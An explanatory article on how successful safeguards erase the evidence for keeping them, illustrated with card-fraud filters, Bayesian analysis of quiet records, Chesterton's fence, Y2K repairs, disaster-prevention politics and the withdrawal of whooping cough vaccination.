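# When blocking a behavior erases the evidence that justified blocking it

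## How a safeguard's success removes the evidence for it

An evidence-erasing loop is a feedback process in which a safeguard's success removes the evidence for keeping it, and people then weaken the safeguard because that evidence is missing. A safeguard here is any rule, filter, patrol, law or monitor that blocks or discourages a behavior. The problem arises wherever people have to decide whether a safeguard is still worth keeping, including in public health, policing, network security and the oversight of AI systems.

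Suppose an online shop keeps losing televisions to people who pay with stolen card numbers. Some weeks after each sale, the real cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back from the shop (a chargeback), so the shop loses both the television and the payment. The shop installs a filter that refuses payments resembling those sales. A year later, a new manager reviews the fraud figures for things to cut. Customers have complained about refused cards, the filter needs upkeep, and there were almost no chargebacks of the kind it was meant to stop in the past twelve months, so the manager switches it off.

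The filter lowers the number of recorded violations. The manager consults the record, takes it to show how much fraud the shop would face without the filter, and so weakens or removes the filter. The manager is right to check the record but misinterprets it.

Businesses use past data to review their fraud rules. The payments company Stripe advises fraud teams to start from how their existing rules perform and what looks normal for the business. Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *ARMS*, automated much of this work at the fraud-detection firm Feedzai. Their program replays past transactions with different rules switched off, compares the resulting decisions with chargebacks and analysts' verdicts, and searches for a smaller set of rules that still performs well enough. For one online merchant, it could drop about half of 193 rules while keeping 95% of the original system's recall (the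 share of fraud caught). For another, it could drop about 80% while keeping false alarms low. Dropping rules saves computing power and analysts' time. But a replay contains only the payments that people attempted while the original rules were running. If one of those rules had scared thieves away, their attempts would be missing from the data, and the rule would look unnecessary.

### The untreated rate

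The manager needed the untreated rate, which is how often the behavior or its harm would occur without the safeguard. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat uses invented figures to show how much this can differ from the recorded rate. Out of a million payments, a model scores 100,000 as too risky. The other 900,000 go through, and 10,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent. If the model blocks all of the 100,000 it scored as too risky, the record contains 10,000 frauds, or 1% of the payments attempted.

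Write *b* for the share of payments blocked, *f*ₐ for the fraud rate among allowed payments and *f*ᵦ for the fraud rate among blocked ones. The untreated rate *U*, for the payments people attempted, is then

$$U = (1-b)\,f_a + b\,f_b$$

The shop knows *b*, the share of payments it blocks, and can work out *f*ₐ, the fraud rate among accepted payments, from chargebacks. It has no data on *f*ᵦ, the fraud rate among blocked payments, because it never sees what would have happened if it had accepted them. The chargeback data are therefore consistent with a fraud rate across all attempted payments, *U*, of anywhere from 1%, if every blocked payment was honest, to 11%, if every one was fraudulent.

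Manapat avoids this problem by letting a random 5% of the risky payments through. In the example, 4,000 of those 5,000 payments are fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the full 100,000 and 90,000 altogether, so *U* is about 9%. This method lets through 4,000 frauds that the filter could have stopped, and the estimate covers only the thieves who still try. Others might come back if the shop removed the filter entirely, and a 5% sample can't be used to count them.

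This number can be missing for a whole country too. *PixSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of fraud on instant payments, searched a survey by Brazil's banking federation and every central-bank document in its archive for the value of fraud prevented before settlement, but found no figure. The absolute levels in its model therefore had no measured figure to anchor them.

### Four ways a record goes quiet

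A quiet record is one with few or no recorded violations while a safeguard is in force. A record can be quiet for at least four reasons even though the danger remains, and these reasons call for different responses.

After a few refusals, thieves may give up on the shop and try somewhere else, and from then on the filter's log shows neither frauds nor blocks. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mechanism among people who are doing nothing wrong. A college's low admission rate for a group may discourage members of that group from applying the next time. Non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant that keeps misunderstanding them, and the developers may find this hard to notice because their data now come only from native speakers.

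Another layer may also stop the attempts earlier. In the systems that Aparício and colleagues studied, a rule that catches a suspected fraud can blacklist the email address or card, and the system immediately declines later payments from it. When several rules match the same payment, the one with the highest priority determines the outcome. A lower-priority rule can therefore seem to have no effect for months, then start to affect decisions when someone switches off the rule above it.

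When a system blocks an action outright, it logs the attempt, but nobody learns whether the action would have done harm. A sample record in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* documentation shows a blocked payment with a risk score of 92 and the status "not_sent_to_network". Because the charge never went through, no cardholder will dispute it. Senthil Nathan points out in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* that the company then cannot find out whether the block was right. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes are known only for the cases that someone allowed through.

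In a trial reported in *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021), the estimate of how much fraud was missed depends heavily on those missing outcomes. For three months, a large app used a system named Daredevil to challenge 12,474 suspicious transactions and verify the customer's payment method. Daredevil passed 7,612 of them and blocked 4,862. Twelve of the passed transactions led to chargebacks, and the paper reports a false negative rate of 0.16%, which is 12 divided by 7,612, the share of passed transactions that led to chargebacks. But a false negative rate usually means the share of all fraud that gets through, which here depends on how many of the 4,862 blocked transactions were fraudulent. If all of them were, Daredevil missed about 0.25% of the fraud it was shown. If only 100 were, it missed nearly 11%. The app did not share the data needed to determine how many were fraudulent.

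Harm can also continue unrecorded. Chargebacks count only the fraud that cardholders notice and report, so *Doing good by fighting fraud* acknowledges that the true amount in its trial may be higher. A thief who switches to purchases too small for the cardholder to notice would disappear from the shop's figures while still stealing. Disputes can also take two months to arrive, so the latest weeks of any chargeback record understate the fraud.

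The danger may really have gone, perhaps because the police have arrested the gang or the banks have made stolen card numbers useless. The chargeback record looks the same as in the other cases. The difference appears only when the shop removes the filter and no fraud follows. A log of attempts helps somewhat. If the filter still refuses hundreds of payments a week, people are still trying to pay in ways that look like fraud, though some of them may be honest customers. An empty log is harder to interpret, because the gang could be in prison or just waiting.

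Some safeguards erase little of the evidence that justifies them. When a courthouse guard finds a gun on a visitor at the door, the guard both prevents a violation and documents it, because carrying the gun in is itself the offense. The guard's log shows how many people still bring weapons, so a year without a shooting need not suggest that the search is pointless. The log omits only the people who left their guns at home. In general, a safeguard preserves most of the evidence for it if it records every attempt and can distinguish harmful attempts from harmless ones.

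Fraud systems come nearest to this when a rule raises an alert and an analyst investigates the payment and decides whether it is fraud. An automatic decline produces no such verdict, and it prevents anyone from seeing how the payment would have turned out. At the merchant with 193 rules, Aparício and colleagues counted about 14 times as many automatically declined transactions as confirmed frauds. They warned that training on those declines creates a feedback loop, excluded them from the training data, and did not let their program change that merchant's decline rules.

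### Three endings

The loop can lead to rule decay, in which a rule loses force because people delete, loosen or neglect it. Loosening a rule probably takes the least courage. Manapat imagines a business complaining that the model blocks its good customers, and someone at the payments company proposing to raise the blocking threshold from a score of 50 to 70. Nobody can say what the change would let through, because the model has been blocking every payment with a score in between. Most of the pressure is to loosen the rule, since customers complain when the shop refuses their cards and nobody reports a theft that didn't happen.

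The safeguard may instead stay in place without being examined. The 193 rules just mentioned did not change in the six months studied, although the researchers' replay suggested that the merchant could do without half of them. Leaving every rule on avoids the manager's mistake, but the business keeps paying for alerts and annoying some honest customers without knowing which rules are worth keeping.

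People may also drop a safeguard and restore it, perhaps several times. The shop removes its filter, fraud returns, chargebacks pile up some weeks later, and the shop puts the filter back. Fraud then falls, and the next manager sees the same low figures that led to the filter's removal. Each round gives some information about how much fraud occurs without the filter, but the shop loses televisions in the process. How long a round lasts depends on how quickly the harm returns and how easily people can trace it to the missing safeguard. Card fraud returns fairly quickly and is fairly easy to trace. Where harm builds up over years, a rule can stay weakened for a long time before anyone connects the two.

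### Ideas that resemble the loop

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that fails because people act on it. Econlib's account of the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about such predictions in 1936, gives the example of warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped spur advances in farming that made the starvation unlikely. The process ends when the forecast fails. An evidence-erasing loop needs no forecast, and it does its damage later, when someone sees that the harm did not occur and cuts back whatever was preventing it. Both can occur in the preparedness paradox, where preparation averts a disaster and people conclude that it was never coming.

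Writers also confuse the loop with the prevention paradox of the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, which concerns how risk and benefit are spread across a population. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (Turner, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Rose's paradox with alcohol. Moderate drinkers each face a lower risk than heavy drinkers, but there are so many more of them that they account for most of the disease drinking causes. A policy that gets everybody to drink a little less can therefore do a great deal of good while barely helping any one drinker. *COVID-19*, a 2020 article on redesigning health policy, describes people's tendency to undervalue prevention when its benefits are hidden as a modern case of Rose's paradox. Both problems can weaken public support for a measure that works, but better data would remove only the loop, since a shop that knew its untreated rate would have no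 reason to make the manager's mistake. Rose's paradox would remain, because a moderate drinker who knew every number would still gain little from drinking less.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that survived some selection while overlooking those that did not. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on damaged bombers in the Second World War. In the popular version, officers want to armor the parts of returning planes that have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to armor the parts that have none, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence that this scene took place, but the reasoning is well attested in Wald's own memoranda and in the recollections of W. Allen Wallis, a member of the same research group.

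Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of those memoranda, includes an example in which 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two and 8 have more. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all the missing planes and that a plane has the same chance *q* of surviving each hit. Each plane that returns with two hits then represents 1/*q*² planes that took two hits or would have if they had stayed in the air. The weights for all the damaged survivors must add up to 80, the number of planes that were hit, including the 20 that were lost. This requires a *q* of about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

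Manapat's arithmetic is similar because each risky payment in the 5% sample represents twenty. Wald's data lacked the planes that the enemy had destroyed, and the air force knew there were 20 of them. The shop's data instead lacks the frauds that its filter prevented. Its log mixes those blocked attempts with honest customers whom the filter also turned away, and the shop doesn't know how many of each there were.

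## What can be inferred when violations stop

The manager who switched off the card filter was following an argument that people make about safeguards of every kind:

1. There have been no recorded violations lately.
2. So the danger is small.
3. The rule is costly.
4. So we should relax the rule.

The block's drawbacks are usually easy to show, and anyone can check the record. The weak point is the inference in the second line. A year without violations should lower an estimate of the danger by an amount that depends on how likely such a year was anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, gives that amount.

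### What one quiet year is worth

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. The essay *Absence of Evidence* applies this definition to unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land, so if unicorns existed, there would be perhaps a 99% chance that somebody had found one. Finding none is therefore a hundred times as likely if unicorns don't exist as if they do, which is strong evidence against them. The contrasting case in *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* is a suspect who doesn't confess. Guilty people often keep quiet, so the lack of a confession is very weak evidence of innocence.

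A year without recorded violations doesn't show whether the danger has gone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 shops with card filters all record no thefts for a year. In 500 of them, the danger is live and the filter works. In 450, the danger has gone. In the other 50, the danger is live but the detector is broken, so thefts go through unrecorded. A manager who doesn't know which kind of shop theirs is can treat these shares as probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%.

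Even a good filter occasionally misses fraud, so suppose that a shop with a live danger and a working filter has a 95% chance of recording no fraud in a year. Shops where the danger has gone or the detector is broken are certain to record none. At the end of the year, 475 + 450 + 50 = 975 shops have recorded no fraud. In 475 of them, or 48.7%, the danger is live and the filter is holding it back. The manager's estimate started at 50%, so it has barely changed.

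Bayes' rule is the same calculation with probabilities in place of shops. For a hypothesis *H*ᵢ and a quiet year *E*,

$$P(H_i \mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

Here *P*(*H*ᵢ) is the probability of the hypothesis before the year began, and *P*(*E* | *H*ᵢ) is the probability of a quiet year if the hypothesis is true. The denominator is the total probability of a quiet year, summed over all the hypotheses. For the working filter, the result is 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.975.

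Now suppose 1,000 shops have no filter, and half of them face a live danger. Each of those 500 shops has only a 5% chance of getting through the year without fraud, so 25 of them do, along with all 500 safe shops. The danger is therefore live in 25 of the 525 shops that had no fraud, or 4.8%. After a year with no recorded fraud, a manager without a filter should lower the probability that the danger is live from 50% to about 5%, while a manager with a filter should leave it roughly unchanged.

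We can infer more from a longer period without violations. If years are independent and a working filter has a 95% chance of getting through each one without a violation, its chance of ten such years in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Hypothesis | Before | After one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger live, rule works | 50% | 48.7% | 37.5% |
| Danger gone | 45% | 46.2% | 56.3% |
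| Danger live, detector broken | 5% | 5.1% | 6.3% |

After ten years, the manager should think it somewhat more likely than not that the danger has gone, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that the fraud would return if the filter were switched off. One year without fraud in a shop with no filter lowers that probability as far as about 58 years without fraud do with the filter on.

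A lack of recorded violations also can't show whether the detector is broken. A year with none recorded is certain if the danger has gone and equally certain if the detector has failed, so the odds between those two hypotheses stay at nine to one however many such years pass. Telling them apart requires testing the detector.

For the unprotected shop, ten quiet years would put the chance of a live danger at about one in ten trillion, which is too low to believe. Long before then, it becomes more likely that one of the assumptions was wrong. For example, thieves may come in waves, so one quiet year makes another more likely.

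### Why a better rule teaches less

The 95% and the 5% in these examples are connected. If violations arrive at random, independently of one another and at an average of three a year, the chance of a year with none is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. A rule that stops a share *s* of them lets through an average of 3(1 − *s*), so

$$P(\text{quiet year}\mid\text{danger live}) = e^{-3(1-s)}$$

The table below starts from even odds that the danger is live and leaves broken detectors aside.

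| Share of violations the rule stops | Chance of a quiet year if the danger is live | Probability of danger after one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | near 0% |
| 50% | 22% | 18% | near 0% |
| 90% | 74% | 43% | 5% |
| 98% | 94% | 49% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a danger, if it persists, would lead to about three recorded violations a year without a rule. With a rule that stops 90% of violations, it would take ten years to record three. Ten years without a recorded violation under the rule are therefore as strong evidence that the danger has passed as one such year without it. If the rule stops every violation, their absence is no evidence that the danger has passed, however long the rule is in place.

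The volume of attempts matters as much as the quality of the rule. A shop that faced 3,000 attempts a year and stopped 98% of them would still expect 60 frauds. If it recorded none, either the attempts had stopped almost completely or the detector had failed. The argument for relaxing a rule is therefore strongest when attempts used to be frequent and the rule is known to miss some, and weakest when attempts were always occasional and the rule misses very few. In both cases, the rate of attempts without the rule (three a year or 3,000) has to come from a source other than the record of no violations.

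### Silence has to count for something

Defenders of a rule can make the opposite mistake and treat the absence of violations as further proof of danger. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on probability from Read the Sequences, takes an example from a book by Robyn Dawes. In February 1942, the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that they were saving it for a coordinated attack. According to the essay, a secret network might hold back, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no network. The lack of sabotage therefore had to lower the probability of a network, if only slightly.

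Warren's mistake is tempting because silence can raise the probability of a particular explanation that predicts it, such as a broken detector or a patient enemy. For the shop, ten years of silence raised the probability of the broken-detector case from 5% to 6.3%. But the total probability that the danger is live, across both live cases, fell from 55% to 44%.

If the absence of violations never counted against a rule, nobody could use a record to show that a rule was useless. The standard joke about this comes from a 1996 episode of *The Simpsons*. A bear wanders into town, the first to do so, and Homer Simpson demands protection. The town sets up a Bear Patrol, and when Homer sees no bears, he concludes that the patrol is working. His daughter Lisa replies that by his logic she could claim that a rock keeps tigers away. Homer misses her point and asks how the rock works.

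Homer can defend the patrol whatever happens. If no bears appear, the patrol is working, and if some do, the town presumably needs a bigger patrol. According to the essay at Read the Sequences, a belief that explains every outcome equally well contains no knowledge. The patrol also costs money, and Homer is soon furious that his taxes have gone up to pay for it. Real organizations accumulate useless safeguards too. The merchant with 193 fraud rules could probably have done without half of them, and a firewall rule that has matched nothing for a year may also be unnecessary.

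Homer's inference fails because there was hardly any danger from bears to begin with, so a quiet year was nearly certain with or without the patrol. If bears had been turning up every week and then stopped when the patrol started, their absence would be good evidence that the patrol worked. With the chances used above, if the danger is real, a quiet year is 19 times as likely with a working rule as with a useless one.

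### Telling a working rule from a rock

Violations that get past a rule can help estimate how many were attempted. If tests show that a shop's fraud filter stops 19 of every 20 frauds, then six successful frauds in a year imply about 120 attempts. But if the filter doesn't work, as many frauds succeed as before the shop installed it. The number of successful frauds therefore means little without either an earlier count or a separate measure of how much the filter catches.

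Logged attempts help show whether the danger is still there. If the shop blocks a payment and then confirms that the card was stolen, it can nearly rule out that the danger has gone. No number of years without violations could do that. Lisa's rock has no such log, since nobody has seen a tiger approach it and turn back. A good deterrent may have no log either, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish it from the rock.

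The simplest comparison is often with places that don't have the rule. Lisa's neighbors have no rocks and no tigers. A shop can compare itself with similar shops that have no filter, but this can mislead in two ways. Shops with the worst fraud are the most likely to install filters, which can make filters look useless or harmful. Thieves blocked by one shop may also move to another, which makes the filter look more valuable than it would be if every shop had one. Letting through a random sample of risky payments, as Manapat did, avoids the first problem but allows some fraud.

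If a rule works through a series of steps, people can check each step even when they can't observe the final outcome. For example, someone can test a fraud filter by sending it a payment from a card known to be stolen. A rock that supposedly keeps tigers away has no steps to check. However, a sound mechanism shows only that the rule would stop the danger if it came. A steel cage would keep tigers out of a garden, but it isn't needed where there are no tigers.

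### Chesterton's fence

People who want to keep an old rule often appeal to Chesterton's fence, which the English writer G. K. Chesterton described in his 1929 book *The Thing*. He imagines a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one tells him to "go away and think", and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain what it is for. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57-The Thing* applies the passage to Catholics who want to reform their Church.

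Chesterton reasons that fences don't grow by themselves. Somebody put this one up, presumably for a reason, and we can't judge whether the reason was good until we know what it was. He doesn't insist that the fence stay, because someone who learns its history may find that its purposes were bad, have since become bad, or no longer serve anyone. He thought Joan of Arc was the sort of person with the best right not to wear a skirt, because she knew why women wore them.

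The shop's manager passes this test. Everyone at the shop knows what the filter is for, and the manager removed it believing it was no longer needed. Chesterton's principle guards against removing a rule without knowing why it exists, but even someone who knows the reason can be misled when the rule erases the evidence that it is still needed.

The principle still helps, because looking for a rule's purpose tends to turn up records from before the rule, which often provide the best available estimate of the untreated rate. Those records can also weaken the case for the rule, as with the town's Bear Patrol, which was set up in response to a single bear.

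### Who has to prove what

Chesterton puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to remove the fence, whereas a law with an expiry date puts it on the people who want to keep the law. When no violations are recorded, the choice of who bears that burden can decide the outcome. After one year without recorded fraud, the manager assigns a 49% probability to the filter holding back fraud and a 46% probability to there being no fraud to hold back, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose.

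The costs give a better guide to where the burden should fall. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is live and the rule works, *L* the yearly loss that the rule would then be preventing, and *C* the yearly cost of the rule. Removing the rule for good pays only if

$$p\,L < C$$

Suppose each fraud costs the shop 3,000 dollars and a live danger would bring three frauds a year without the filter, so *L* is about 9,000 dollars. If the filter costs 1,000 dollars a year, the shop should keep it until *p* falls below 11%, which would take about forty quiet years. If the filter costs 6,000 dollars a year, the shop should have dropped it at the start, when *p* was 50%. Ten quiet years change the decision only if the filter costs between about 3,400 and 4,500 dollars a year.

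This calculation assumes the shop removes the filter permanently. If the shop can restore it as soon as it learns of a fraud, it risks much less. If the danger is live, the shop would suffer the first fraud and, on average, another half a fraud in the two months before the dispute arrives, for a loss of about 4,500 dollars. With *p* at 49%, the expected loss is about 2,200 dollars. The shop also has a 46% chance of saving 1,000 dollars every year afterward, so the experiment would pay for itself in roughly five years. The quiet record was far too weak to justify removing the filter for good, but the shop might reasonably switch it off for a while and watch for fraud.

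Lifting a rule to see whether violations return isn't an option when the first violation could be a disaster. The operator of a nuclear reactor can't test the need for an emergency shutdown system by removing it and waiting for a meltdown. When the potential harm is large and permanent, whoever wants to relax the rule should have to produce more evidence than a record without violations. The rule's defenders should have to explain why nobody may try going without it if the harm would be small and people could quickly restore the rule. In both cases, the people who run the rule are usually the only ones who can log attempted violations and test whether the system detects them, so it seems fair to make them responsible for doing so.

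### Quiet records without any safeguard

When a type of catastrophe is rare, even people who take no precautions usually go a long time without one. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines two civilizations, one that tracks and deflects asteroids and one that ignores them. After each year without an impact, the careless civilization judges its policy a success. If an asteroid hits, nobody is left to revise that judgment. The essay concludes that people should be very suspicious of neglect that seems to be working.

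Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put a related argument into a formula. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period of the past and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among the possible histories that still contain people at the end, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

Suppose there is an even chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a million years, and a one-in-ten chance that anyone survives it. Only 9% of the histories that leave survivors then include an eruption, so survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would put it 5.5 times too low.

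*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects the claim that people's inability to observe their own extinction creates a bias like survivorship bias. A commenter on a forum post about the paper (Rose, 2024, of the same name) gives a small example in which the risk of extinction per period is equally likely to be 50% or zero. Half of the risky worlds survive the first period and all of the safe ones do, so a survivor should lower the probability of living in a risky world from one half to one third. The same calculation applies to a quiet year in an unprotected shop, and the commenter argues that it also applies to a day without rain. People who have never seen rain and therefore put its chance at zero are also underestimating it, although rain kills no observers.

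If that is right, survival is evidence of safety, but weak evidence, mainly because the catastrophes in question are rare. If an asteroid strikes once every 100,000 years, the chance of a century without a strike is 99.9%, so such a century should lower a 50% belief that the hazard exists only to 49.97%. Better evidence has to come from something other than the absence of catastrophes. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the date when our civilization appeared. If planet-destroying events were very frequent, almost all civilizations would have arisen much earlier than ours did, so our late arrival puts an upper limit on how frequent such events can be.

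## The preparedness paradox and protections that were withdrawn

The preparedness paradox is the claim that effective preparation makes a danger look smaller than it was. For example, if a levee keeps a town's houses dry when the river rises, residents may decide that the river was never much of a threat and question whether the levee was worth building.

The preparedness paradox concerns only what people believe after a disaster fails to arrive. The residents may think the levee was a waste of money and still maintain it. In 2022, the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that nobody talks about the ozone hole or acid rain anymore, and suggested that neither had been worth worrying about. Governments had acted against both, and the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals stayed in force despite his view. An evidence-erasing loop also requires that the mistaken belief lead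 people to weaken the protection.

The phrase has had other meanings. General Omar Bradley told a congressional subcommittee in 1949 that military planners faced a "preparedness paradox", because a country had to pay for defense to keep its army ready but could bankrupt itself by doing so. A 2017 survey of aerospace and defense executives used the phrase to describe how almost two thirds felt well prepared for geopolitical changes, which they could not influence, but felt unprepared for changes in technology, which they could influence. The current meaning became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, so older uses of the phrase don't show that people noticed this effect long ago.

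### The Year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing these programs. When the date came, some receipts were misdated, some ticketing systems failed, and some satellite and nuclear plant systems had problems, but power, banking and telephones kept working. Many people concluded that the threat had never been serious, and many programmers replied that nothing serious had happened because they had fixed the programs.

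The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from programs that nobody had repaired. An engineer could set the clock forward on a copy of an old program and watch what it did, a kind of test that flood planners can't run. Some programs also failed before 2000 because they had to process later dates. In 1997, a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Other faults were missed during the repairs. In Sheffield, England, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in 2000 and gave about 150 of them wrong results from screening for Down syndrome. The fault was therefore real and could do serious harm. We can't tell from these cases how many of the repaired programs would have failed badly, or how many failures staff could have fixed in an afternoon.

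Skeptics pointed to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which started late, spent much less, and had no obvious trouble. This is the same comparison as the one with Lisa Simpson's neighbors, and it is a serious objection, because if two-digit dates were about to bring down power grids, some country that prepared carelessly should have lost power.

But those countries benefited from repairs made elsewhere, and some depended less on computers. Many used foreign software, so once an American company had repaired a program, its customers in Italy could get the repaired version too. One country's software repairs protect others and make doing nothing look safe, whereas a fraud filter may push thieves toward other shops. Late starters could also copy methods that others had paid to develop and skip equipment others had found harmless.

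If a country that checked only its most important systems did about as well as one that checked everything, then the extra checking probably bought little. The comparison can't show what would have happened without any repairs, because every country made some. A fairer test would compare losses among organizations with similar software, some of which made repairs and some of which waited for failures. The evidence roughly suggests that the core repairs were necessary and some of the rest was excessive.

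### Whether voters reward prevention

If people undervalue disasters that didn't happen, politicians should gain little by preventing them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched each county's votes with federal spending there on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself in other elections and adjusted for national swings, so that counties that always vote Republican or always flood don't distort the result.

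Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over about the same period, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

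Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. Counties that received 1% more of it over two election cycles had about 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending averaged about $670 million over two cycles, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49 million in damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including benefits in later years, with allowance for interest and wear, raises the figure to about $15. Based on the standard error, the 95% range for the $7.37 estimate is roughly $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund, so the next project might be worth less.

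One explanation they offer is that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the spending, which is again the problem of the missing untreated rate. None of their tests isolates this explanation, and one result suggests that voters may simply reward money they receive. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won none, even though people can see that work being done. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward prevention if the money were paid directly to them.

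Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election returns don't measure what voters want. In their national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and preferred candidates who offered it. People may not vote the way they answer surveys, but the study also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy event, but seldom learn that an official has spent money on prevention. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If this is right, officials can neglect prevention even though voters value it, because officials expect no reward for it and so don't publicize what they have done.

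Support for protection can also fade when no success has hidden the danger. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. According to Healy and Malhotra, the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the true drop was probably smaller, but residents had seen the levees fail, so the drop can't be blamed on successful protection. By then people had other worries, including crime.

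### Whooping cough after vaccination fell

Voting patterns can show that people neglect a protection, but to see what happens without it, we can look at cases where it was withdrawn. Several countries cut back vaccination against whooping cough (pertussis), a bacterial infection that is especially dangerous to babies. *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998) compared eight countries where opposition had disrupted vaccination with four that had kept it up. Reported rates of the disease were 10 to 100 times lower in those four countries.

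The vaccine in question was the whole-cell type, made from killed bacteria, which doctors usually gave together with vaccines for diphtheria and tetanus. Coverage fell quickly in some places:

| Country | Coverage before | Coverage after | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | nearly 80% of infants (1974) | 10% (1976) | More than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979 |
| Sweden | 90% (1974) | 12% (1979) | In 1980–1983, about 1 in 30 children under five reported ill each year |
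| Ireland | more than 60% (early 1970s) | 30% (after 1976) | Epidemics in 1985 and 1989 |

Reported cases understate the true number, and countries count them differently. The comparison between countries is also weaker than it looks, because a country that resists vaccination may differ in other ways. The timing within each country is more convincing. Japan had few cases and no deaths in 1974, an epidemic three years after vaccination coverage collapsed, and a steep fall in cases once it began using a new vaccine in 1981. This is close to switching the shop's fraud filter off and on again, except that children became ill while the protection was reduced.

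The loop is also easiest to see in Japan. Activists there argued that vaccination was no longer necessary because there was "practically no more pertussis in the community". News reports of neurological reactions, rather than this argument, started the retreat from vaccination during a wider debate about the safety of smallpox vaccine. The health ministry suspended the whooping cough vaccine after two infants died within 24 hours of receiving it. The low number of cases made it easier to regard the vaccine as the greater danger.

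Sweden's experience with the whooping cough vaccine partly fits the preparedness paradox. In 1967, the physician Justus Ström claimed that the disease had become milder because of economic, social and medical progress, and questioned the need for the vaccine. By 1975, however, cases were rising, and some vaccinated children were falling ill. Swedish pediatricians lost confidence in the vaccine partly because it seemed to be failing, which is an ordinary reason to drop a safeguard, whether or not its success has hidden the danger.

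Whooping cough vaccination in Britain declined after a 1974 report attributed 36 neurological reactions to the vaccine, and after months of television and press coverage. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* traces the opposition to a suspicion of vaccines dating from the nineteenth century's compulsory vaccination laws, and rejects the idea that it arose simply because parents were no longer familiar with the disease. Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* judges the parents' worry mistaken but reasonable, because the whole-cell vaccine had unpleasant side effects compared with other vaccines. Vaccination rates recovered after a national review confirmed that the vaccine prevented serious disease and the government began paying doctors who met vaccination targets.

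The vaccine's success probably also contributed to this less directly. When whooping cough was common, parents weighed a sore arm and a fever against a disease they had seen. Once it was rare, they saw only the side effects. Gangarosa and colleagues also cite an analysis by Fine and Clarkson in which parents make no mistake but still have a reason to leave vaccination to others. If nearly everyone else has vaccinated their children, the disease can barely spread, so vaccinating one more child does that child little good and still carries a small risk. Better information about the untreated rate would not remove that reason, just as it would not persuade Rose's moderate drinker.

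Low case numbers alone did not cause a withdrawal, though. Hungary reported less than one case per 100,000 people for almost thirty years and kept vaccinating nearly every child. Poland and East Germany had similar results with coverage of about 95%. The United States had its own safety scare in the early 1980s, with a television program, a popular book and lawsuits that drove some manufacturers out of the market, but coverage at school entry was still 90–95%. School requirements and the support of doctors' organizations helped. Low case numbers seem to have made vaccination vulnerable, and whether coverage fell depended on what else happened and on how easily parents could opt out.

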